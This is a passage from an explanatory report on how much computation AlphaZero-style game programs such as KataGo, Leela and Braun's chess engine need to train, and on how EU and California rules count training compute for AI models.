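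The comparison with AlphaZero itself is less certain. Jane Street puts AlphaZero's Go training at 41 TPU-years (5,000 TPUs for three days), but the run in *Science* lasted 13 days, or 178 TPU-years. KataGo has never played AlphaZero, so neither figure shows how much computation KataGo saved at equal strength.

### Where KataGo's savings came from

Wu measured the effect of each main technique by ablation, which means training again with that technique removed. Each of these runs lasted about two days. The table shows how much longer training took to reach the same rating without each technique.

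| Technique | Training time without it | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | 1.65 times as long | Yes |
| Global pooling | 1.60 | No |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts at the end of games | 1.55 | Yes |
| Varying the number of simulations | 1.37 | No |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 | No |
| Forced exploration, removed again from the training targets | 1.25 | No |

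Multiplying these factors gives a roughly ninefold saving in computation. The four general techniques account for a factor of 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones for 2.6. Multiplying assumes that the techniques don't overlap, but Wu suspected that 9 was too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended.

Varying the number of simulations per move helps balance the needs of learning to predict results and learning to choose moves. Each game provides only one result, so learning to predict results takes many games, but these can use shallow searches. Learning to choose moves takes deep searches, because a shallow search mostly repeats the network's first guess. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for every move. KataGo gave a random quarter of its moves a full search of 600 simulations, later 1,000, and the rest a fast search of 100, later 200. It trained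 only on the positions with full searches. The later settings averaged 400 simulations a move, half of AlphaZero's number, so KataGo could play twice as many games with the same number of simulations.

The ownership target gives the network more to learn from each game. In Go, the result depends on how many points of the board each player owns at the end. If the network loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. KataGo also had to predict the owner of every point, so a mistake about the corner produced a large error there and a small one elsewhere.

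Global pooling changes the network itself. In a purely convolutional network, information must pass through many layers to cross the board. At a few places in the network, KataGo calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them back to every point.

The last two general techniques change what the network learns about moves. The first trains the network to predict the opponent's reply as well, which gives it a second target for each position with almost no extra computation. The second, forced exploration, gives each randomly suggested move a minimum number of simulations, since a good move can look bad at first. Most of these moves are bad, so KataGo subtracts the extra simulations before training. Otherwise the network would learn to play moves that were searched only to meet the minimum.

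A ninefold saving leaves a factor of more than 5 unexplained. Some of it probably comes from KataGo's growing network, which all the ablation runs kept. The network started with 6 blocks of 96 filters, when each evaluation took about a twenty-fourth of the arithmetic it took at the final size. It reached AlphaZero's size, 20 blocks of 256 filters, only after seven and a half days. Wu attributed some of the remaining difference to engineering.

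### Which savings carry over to chess?

The most direct test is in Braun's *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which describes training a chess program from random weights on one machine. Braun tried many of KataGo's ideas and kept about half of them in some form.

Varying the number of simulations from move to move didn't work. Braun searched a quarter of the moves with 600 simulations and the rest with 150. The fast searches took 43% of the search work, but the program didn't use their positions as main training examples. In Go, fast searches make up for this by allowing more games to be finished. Extra games helped less in chess, where games are shorter and the network was already learning to predict results well. Braun went back to using the same number of simulations for every move, raising it from 300 to 600 during the run.

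Chess has no territory, so the ownership target has no direct equivalent. Braun's network instead predicted how many moves were left and the search's choice at the next move. Both are plausible substitutes, but Braun didn't run a long test with and without them. Global pooling seemed to speed up learning without clearly raising the final strength. Braun also kept forced exploration and the growing network in the program.

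In chess, reusing positions may save more computation. AlphaZero used each position less than once on average, even though producing it took a lot of computation. Braun used each one about four times, and in 90-minute trials, using them six or eight times gave similar strength. Reuse has limits, since ELF OpenGo trained badly when it had far fewer than ten new games per training step, probably because the network was memorising positions.

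Another way to get more from each game is to change where it starts. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), AlphaZero needs so much computation partly because it starts every game from the opening position. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) started games of Connect Four and small-board Go from saved positions. This improved training, and adding KataGo's varied simulations or its forced exploration improved it further. About half of Braun's chess games started from saved positions where the search had found a promising move that the program hadn't played.

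Braun found little waste in the search itself. Storing evaluations for reuse would save little, because fully identical positions made up at most about 4% of evaluations. Different move orders often lead to the same arrangement of pieces, but the positions can still differ in castling rights or in how close they are to a draw by repetition. A version that ended some searches early skipped 14% of the simulations but shortened the training cycle by only 3%, because self-play and weight updates ran at the same time. Another version learned to predict which positions needed less search, but its networks were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker.

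### Exchanging training for search

All these comparisons depend on what counts as the same strength. A program can play better because its network has trained longer or because it searches more during the match. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training and search can replace each other.

Jones used Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their two sides of a board. Its rules are simple and the board can be any size. He trained about 200 networks, each on a single GPU, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions during training, which took about 500 GPU-hours. He then played the versions against each other and found the strongest one for each amount of training computation.

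At first, extra training barely improved the networks' play. Strength then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation, before levelling off as the networks approached perfect play. During the steep rise, a program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

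On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 positions a move. A network with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. If this rate applied to AlphaZero, a network with four hours of training would need about 2.6 times as much search to match one with nine hours. DeepMind could have provided that with 10 TPUs in the match instead of 4, or with two and a half minutes a move instead of one. The training needed to reach a given strength therefore depends on the match hardware and the time per move.

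The Hex rate may not hold in chess, where search seems to bring smaller returns as it gets deeper. With the same trained network, Braun measured these ratings:

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The deeper searches also followed up to 16 paths at once, which saves time but makes each simulation slightly less useful, so the table understates their benefit a little. The benefit is different in Go, where Tian and colleagues found that doubling the search added about 200 Elo points to the strength of ELF OpenGo's final network.

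Search can't easily make up for a weak network either. Braun trained a smaller network, with about a thirteenth as many weights as the large one, on the large network's games. With 100,000 simulations per move, the smaller network reached a rating of 2,873, roughly the level of the large network with 1,000.

### Chess from the rules on one machine

Braun's main run took two and a half days on eight Nvidia RTX 4070 SUPER cards, a consumer model from 2024. It produced 3.25 million games with about 100 billion simulations, compared with AlphaZero's 3.2 trillion. Renting the machine cost $43.20.

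The network was also much smaller than AlphaZero's. It grew from 12 blocks of 128 filters to 14 blocks of 160, so one evaluation took about 0.46 billion operations at first and 0.84 billion later. Self-play therefore took roughly 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/150 of AlphaZero's total.

| | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo | KataGo | Braun's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Chess | Go | Go | Chess |
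| Self-play hardware | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 V100s | About 27 V100s | 8 RTX 4070 SUPERs |
| Time | 9 hours | 16 days | 19 days | 2.5 days |
| Chip-hours | 45,000 | 768,000 | 12,300 | 480 |
| Games | 44 million | 20 million | 4.2 million | 3.25 million |
| Strength | Beat Stockfish 8 | Superhuman | Beat ELF OpenGo | Level with a restricted Stockfish 13 |

The rating of 3,251 comes from a 100-game match in which Braun's program scored 53% against Stockfish 13. Stockfish could search only 200,000 positions a move, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. Braun's program ran 100,000 simulations, which takes an estimated three and a half seconds on one card.

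This is probably well short of AlphaZero's strength. In DeepMind's rating games, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions in the one second it had for each move, slightly fewer than Braun's program. But its opponent, Stockfish 8, searched about 70 million positions a second according to Silver and colleagues, 350 times Stockfish 13's limit in Braun's match. Stockfish 13 judges positions much better than Stockfish 8, though hardly well enough to make up for searching so many fewer.

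More training with the same method wouldn't close the gap. In a later continuation of the training, the average rating rose by 3 points over the last nine hours. A still larger network brought no clear gain in the time available. Braun expects longer training to add tens of Elo points at most. He suggests testing much larger networks, deeper searches in self-play, less reuse and a larger store of positions, all of which would take more computation.

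The program also had slightly more help than AlphaZero. It learned only from its own games, but its input included the number of pieces of each type and whether the two sides had bishops on opposite colours, which AlphaZero had to work out from the board.

The $43.20 leaves out the experiments that led to the final settings, and those experiments can cost far more than the run. In *The Cost of Reinforcement Learning for Game Engines* (2022), De Goede, Kampert and Varbanescu applied AlphaZero's method to the board game Hive. They tried 10 ways of representing the game, none of which produced superhuman play, and estimated that finding the best one could take more than 20 years of computing.

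*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes using less computation by changing how the search treats the opponent. After the first few simulations through a position where the opponent is to move (five in the main test), the search stops looking for better replies and keeps choosing among them in the same proportions as before. This steers the game towards positions that a short search misjudges, which are the most useful ones for training the network.

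At a similar balance of wins and draws, Joshi's search scored 60% in 100 games against AlphaZero's approach of choosing some moves at random, a lead of 70 Elo points. With so few games, the true lead could be about 20 to 120. Joshi suggests that a full training run might need only hundreds of thousands of games, but hasn't tried one. Joshi bases this partly on Leela networks trained for games in which one side starts without a piece. Those networks needed only about 200,000 games, but they started from fully trained Leela networks.

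### Training on another engine's work

Many recent chess networks take little computation to train because another program has already done the most computationally demanding part. Their training figures leave out that program's computation, so they can't be compared directly with AlphaZero's.

The strongest example is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item and learns which squares matter to each other in a given position. In 2,000-game matches at three time limits, Leela Chess Zero played more than 100 Elo points stronger with this transformer than with a convolutional network of about the same size. Leela also won three Top Chess Engine Championship side events with transformers, beating Stockfish in the final of one.

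Monroe and colleagues trained this network on existing games instead of generating new ones. The games came from an April 2024 Leela training run that used 600 simulations a move and a transformer with 100 million weights. They kept only games played after the transformer had stopped improving, so they also skipped the weak early games that a program starting from the rules has to play.

In early experiments, it made almost no difference whether the games came from convolutional networks or transformers. Good games seem to remain useful for later designs, so publishing them is one of the simplest ways to save computation.

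The new design also saves computation each time the network runs. The table compares networks that choose moves without search. "Policy" means playing the move to which the network gives the highest probability, and "value" means evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the move with the best result.

| Network | Learned from | Rating | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela transformer, policy | Leela's games | 2,374 | 7.6 billion |
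| Leela transformer, value | Leela's games | 2,466 | 152 billion |
| Leela convolutional network, policy | Leela's games | 2,096 | 12.5 billion |
| DeepMind's 270-million-weight transformer, value | Stockfish's evaluations | 2,299 | 427 billion |

The earlier paper *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that its transformer clearly outperforms AlphaZero with an eighth of the computation. This seems to refer to running the networks, since the later paper counts operations that way. The claim doesn't mean that anyone trained a network of AlphaZero's strength from the rules with an eighth of the computation. A better network should also reduce the computation needed for self-play, but confirming that would require a training run from random weights.

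DeepMind's transformer in the table learned from positions that Stockfish had evaluated. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a similar network that learned from Stockfish 17. Both networks depend on Stockfish's searches and the years of testing that made those searches good. They show how much chess knowledge fits into a network that doesn't search, but they give little indication of how much computation it takes to discover that knowledge.

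### What would AlphaZero's strength take today?

Braun's run gives a basis for estimating what AlphaZero's would cost on newer hardware. AlphaZero's self-play took about 150 times as many operations, so at the same speed it would take 72,000 hours on one RTX 4070 SUPER. Braun's machine would need about a year and would cost $6,500 to rent for that time. The actual time and cost may be somewhat lower, because GPUs tend to run wide networks like AlphaZero's more efficiently.

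KataGo's results suggest that better methods could reduce the computation by a factor of 2.6 to 14. The lower estimate counts only KataGo's general techniques, without the varied simulations that failed in chess. The higher one takes KataGo's full factor of 50 over ELF OpenGo and removes only the gains from varied simulations and Go-specific techniques. It is probably close to the upper limit, since part of the 50 reflects ELF OpenGo's inefficiency.

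| Method | Hours on one card | Time on eight cards | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's, unchanged | 72,000 | 1 year | $6,500 |
| With a saving of 2.6 | 28,000 | 5 months | $2,500 |
| With a saving of 14 | 5,000 | 1 month | $450 |

A chess program that starts with only the rules could therefore probably reach AlphaZero's level in one to five months on a single machine with eight consumer graphics cards. This estimate assumes that the computational savings measured in Go also apply to chess at the highest level, and that the developers already know which settings work.

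## How should training effort be reported so that results can be compared?

A useful report of AlphaZero's training effort gives the time, hardware, number of arithmetic operations, number of games and cost, all for the same point in training. These measure different things, so no single one is enough. The report also separates the computing used to generate games from the computing used to learn from them, because the widest disagreement about AlphaZero's total probably comes from leaving out the computing used to generate games.

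### What each measure is good for

Wall-clock time shows how long a laboratory with the same machines would need to repeat a result. This matters to researchers because a team whose runs take nine hours can test a new idea every day, while one whose runs take nine weeks can test only about six a year. But wall-clock time is a poor basis for comparing laboratories. Braun's chess program trained for two and a half days, almost seven times as long as AlphaZero, yet used only about 1/150 as many operations.

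Chip-hours measure how much hardware time a run takes away from other uses. The total is the same whether 5,000 chips run for nine hours or 500 run for 90. Chip-hours work well for comparing runs within one laboratory but badly for comparing runs on different chips, since a TPU could do as much work in an hour as an old K80 does in 25. Counting operations avoids most of that problem, so runs made years apart can be compared. But it ignores the time chips spend idle and counts an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one.

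The number of games measures how much experience the program had, which is closest to what people usually mean by learning quickly. The cost in dollars shows who could afford the run, but prices change. AlphaZero's self-play would have cost about $150,000 at Google's 2018 rental price and about $6,500 at the price Braun paid.

| Measure | Question | AlphaZero, whole chess run | Leela, test10 run | Leela, until it beat the current Stockfish |
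|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | How soon could someone repeat it? | 9 hours | 9 weeks | 15 months |
| Chip-hours | How much hardware did it occupy? | 45,000 (self-play TPUs) | | |
| Operations | How much arithmetic did it take? | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²² | |
| Games | How much experience did it need? | 44 million | 52 million | |
| Money | Who could afford it? | $150,000 to $300,000, rented in 2018 | | |

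Some of Leela's cells are blank because the project counted its volunteers' games but not their hardware time or spending. Leela's test10 run was slightly larger than AlphaZero's run in operations and games, but it took about 170 times as long.

Adding chips shortens only the work that a program can divide among them. AlphaZero's games were easy to spread across chips, but its 700,000 training steps had to run in sequence, one every 46 milliseconds. With 50,000 self-play chips, DeepMind could have generated its 44 million games in under an hour, but the training steps would still have taken nine hours at that pace.

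### Did AlphaZero learn chess quickly?

AlphaZero learns chess in far less time than a person does, but it has to play many more games. Many readers considered only the time when they took "four hours" to mean that it learns far faster.

A professional who played ten games a day for 30 years, a generous assumption, would play about 110,000 games. AlphaZero had played about 19 million by the time it passed Stockfish, or roughly 170 such careers. It reached 110,000 games after about 80 seconds. At that point it had completed some 1,700 training steps, compared with 300,000 when it passed Stockfish, so it was presumably still playing like a beginner.

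*Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) treats these millions of games as a problem of sample efficiency, which is how much a program learns from each example. It looks for ways to reduce the number of games.

The comparison is unfair to AlphaZero in some ways. A professional learns from coaches, books and other people's games, while AlphaZero had only the rules. Silver and colleagues looked at the 12 most popular human openings, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database, and found that AlphaZero had discovered all 12 by itself and played them often during training. A person who knew only the rules and played only against themselves might not find them in 110,000 games. AlphaZero also ended up much stronger than any human. A fairer comparison would use the number of games it needed to reach a professional's level, but DeepMind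 didn't report that.

Comparison with earlier programs that learned chess is the best argument that AlphaZero's speed was impressive. Silver and colleagues report that KnightCap reached the level of a human master, Giraffe that of an international master, and DeepChess, which learned from human games, that of a strong grandmaster. All of them added what they had learned to a conventional chess search with many handmade improvements, but they were still far behind the best engines. AlphaZero passed one of those engines in an afternoon without the handmade parts. In shogi, with almost the same settings, it passed Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, in less than two hours.

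### Could anyone with 5,000 chips have done it?

There is also a good case for the opposite reading, that AlphaZero's strength came from the chips and the method hardly mattered. On this view, Google got its games sooner than anyone else could. A single TPU would have needed 2.3 years to play the games that 5,000 played in four hours, and nobody outside Google could rent TPUs in 2017. Leela's volunteers later reached about the same strength with largely the same method on donated hardware. In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, strength rose steadily with computation over a wide range.

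But Leela's history is also good evidence that hardware wasn't enough. Test10 fell short of AlphaZero despite using slightly more computation, probably because of bugs and because the developers had to guess some settings.

Keeping 5,000 chips busy at once is hard, since chips sit idle whenever one part of a program waits for another. AlphaZero avoided much of this waiting because each chip played its own games and new networks went into use without the test that AlphaGo Zero ran on them. When Facebook tried that test, it slowed self-play more than fivefold.

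The drawback of working this way is that the trainer learns from slightly old games. AlphaZero drew its positions from the last million games, which the chips took about 12 minutes to produce. Training produced a new network every 46 seconds, so the oldest of those games came from a network about 16 versions out of date, but AlphaZero kept improving anyway.

DeepMind's independent runs reached similar strength, which also counts in the method's favour. If only one run in ten had worked, the result would have taken ten times as much computing as a single run.

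The four hours show how well AlphaZero's training can be spread over many chips, but they are poor evidence of how much it learned from each game. KataGo used much less computing to train in Go, which suggests that AlphaZero learned rather little from each game by later standards.

### The same choice in language models

Developers of language models now face the same choice about what to count. After a model has learned from existing text, many developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. These attempts, called rollouts, are like AlphaZero's games in that the model has to produce them as its own training data, and has to produce more as it improves.

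Generating the attempts often takes most of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that it took 91% of reinforcement learning time for a mathematics model and 84% for a programming model when answers were limited to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments). With a limit of 32,000 or more, the share was over 95%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% at the 16,000-token limit.

Generation takes a smaller share of training time when models are smaller and answers are shorter. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), it took at least half the training time for a model with 1.5 billion weights on four GPUs. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with fairly short answers and 58% on one with longer reasoning.

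Generation can account for a much smaller share of a training run's operations than of its time. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time loading weights from memory. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, while training on it takes about six. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations, even if it takes 90% of the time. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, generation's share rises to 77%. In AlphaZero's chess run, generating games accounted for 99.7% of the operations.

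Leaving out the computing used to generate data would therefore understate the operation count much less for a typical language model than for AlphaZero, but it could still hide most of the chip-hours the language model spent on reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that China's DeepSeek was the only company with a released reasoning model that had shared details of how it divided its computation. About 20% of the total for its R1 model went to training after the initial stage. They say they probably wouldn't have expected such a large share a year earlier. For comparison, they estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B on example answers took only about 1% as much computation as the initial training.

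According to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), developers typically discard most of the attempts after the update they were made for. Regulators have therefore had to decide whether data that a developer generates and then discards should count.

### How current rules count

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" of large-scale harm, which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the operations. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

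AlphaZero would be exempt. One of the examples in the guidelines is almost the same case. A model that can only play chess or video games isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, about 100 times AlphaZero's total. But a developer could train a general-purpose model in a similar way, and the counting rules would then matter a great deal.

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model poses a systemic risk, it counts "the cumulative amount of compute used to train the model", including compute used to generate synthetic data (data made by a model). For other general-purpose models, it counts "the total amount of compute directly contributing to parameter updates", meaning changes to the model's weights. AlphaZero's total is 9.7 × 10²¹ operations under the first definition. Under the second, it is either the same or only 2.6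 × 10¹⁹, depending on whether playing a training game contributes "directly" to the updates.

The narrow reading could have the strange result that a model is above the threshold for systemic risk but below the one for being general-purpose at all. If a run with AlphaZero's proportions were about a thousand times larger, it would reach the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, but its updates alone would take 2.7 × 10²² operations. The Commission's usual sign that a model is general-purpose is that its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission could still treat the model as general-purpose on the basis of its abilities.

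Erben and colleagues support the broader reading. They use almost the same phrase as the Commission, and count any computation that updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They apply this test to AlphaGo Zero and conclude that self-play clearly counts. They estimate that generating a move took 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and learning from it took 10¹¹, which matches 1,600 network evaluations for the search and the equivalent of three for learning.

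One of their reasons is that AlphaGo Zero's positions would lose much of their value for training an entirely different model. That is doubtful, at least for chess, because an older Leela network's games worked well for training Monroe and colleagues' new design. The conclusion still holds, since AlphaZero couldn't have become strong without self-play.

The guidelines also count the computing that produced discarded data. If a developer generates 100 samples that aren't publicly accessible and trains on the best 10, the operations for generating all 100 count. The operations for generating positions that AlphaZero never trained on would therefore count too.

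Developers don't, however, have to count the computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Read literally, this exemption would have let DeepMind reduce its total by a factor of about 370 just by putting its games online. The same would apply to Leela if its volunteers' games count as publicly accessible. The Commission probably had in mind model-written text already on the web, and it might not accept this argument from a developer that published its own data.

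Developers can also leave out tests of the finished model and exploratory research. DeepMind's matches against Stockfish wouldn't count, and most of its earlier experiments probably wouldn't either. All operations count equally whatever their precision, so AlphaZero's 8-bit arithmetic would count in full. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. The range estimated for AlphaZero from published information, 5 × 10²¹ to 1.5 × 10²², is wider than that, but DeepMind could presumably make a more precise estimate from its own records.

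California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Operations on integer chips like the first-generation TPU therefore clearly count. The total covers the first run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and any "other material modifications". It seems to include generated attempts, since reinforcement learning requires them, but the definition has no specific rule for discarded attempts or public data.

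AlphaZero would be exempt in California too. Its chess run was about 10,000 times too small, and the law covers only models that were trained on a broad data set and can adapt to many kinds of tasks (Mayer Brown, 2025). The definitions may change, because the state's Department of Technology must review them every year, according to the National Law Review.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if that computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, according to a California State Assembly analysis. As computing gets cheaper, a model needs more operations to reach the cost threshold. At Google's 2018 price, 10²⁶ operations of AlphaZero's kind would have cost about $1.5 billion. At the price Braun paid for consumer cards, they would cost about $67 million, and the bill would not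 have covered the model.

### Is training computation the right thing to regulate?

Even a perfect count of training operations might be a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) summarises objections from several researchers, including Hooker, who argues that thresholds are shortsighted because they ignore the computation a model uses after training. Ansari says the European Union's threshold, a revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary code all leave this computation out. It can make a chess program much stronger. Braun's network gained almost 800 Elo points, without extra training, when it ran 100 simulations per move instead of none.

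*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that thresholds also become outdated, because they stay fixed while the computation behind leading models doubles about every six months. It adds that regulators rely on developers' own figures, which they cannot independently check. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the European Union for relying on a single number, which it says departs from the AI Act's original, technologically neutral approach.

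Supporters of thresholds accept many of these points. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which has the same main title as the later study by Erben and colleagues, recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what matters and what regulators can measure. The main practical advantage of training compute thresholds is that developers can estimate training computation before there is a model to test.

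Erben and colleagues also propose that developers check their figures by making two estimates, one from their hardware and one from the size of the model and its training data. In the 23 cases the researchers compared, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For AlphaZero, a hardware estimate that included self-play would be about 370 times as high as an estimate based only on the training steps, so the omission of self-play would be obvious.

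Taking the geometric mean of the two estimates would be a mistake here because they cover different work. The result, 5 × 10²⁰ operations, would describe neither the whole run nor the training steps.

### A short reporting template

Research on faster reinforcement learning has similar reporting problems. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods and found that researchers had measured only one kind of saving for 67 of them, either faster use of the hardware or less work for the model. Results also depend on which part of training researchers time. The DORA system generated attempts up to 8.2 times as fast as its baseline, but complete training was only 2.12 times as fast.

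One proposed common measure is the training effort needed to first reach a stated level of quality, preferably plotted as a curve. The four-hour figure is one point on such a curve, with Stockfish's rating as the level of quality. Silver and colleagues provide the other points in their graph of AlphaZero's rating against training steps. Self-play took about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per step, so readers can convert the steps into operations if they assume an even pace.

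Gholipour and colleagues also list what researchers should publish with any claim about efficiency, including the baseline, the hardware, the workload and the evidence of quality. The template below adapts that list to programs that learn from their own games. Its AlphaZero figures refer to the moment the program passed Stockfish, unless marked otherwise.

| What to report | AlphaZero, chess | Basis |
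|---|---|---|
| Result and test | Rating passes Stockfish 8 at one second per move | Reported |
| Hardware used in the test | One machine with 4 TPUs | Reported |
| Wall-clock time | 4 hours (whole run: 9 hours) | Reported |
| Chips generating games | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | Reported |
| Chips updating the network | 64 second-generation TPUs in the preprint, 16 in *Science* | Reported inconsistently |
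| Self-play chip-hours | 20,000 | Calculated |
| Games played | 19 million, with 800 simulations per move | Calculated from reported totals |
| Self-play compute | 4.3 × 10²¹ operations, probably 8-bit | Estimated |
| Update compute | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations | Estimated |
| Cost of self-play | $67,000 to $130,000 at Google's 2018 rental price | Estimated |
| Repeated runs | Similar strength in all runs | Reported without the number of runs |
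| Earlier experiments and tuning | | Not reported |
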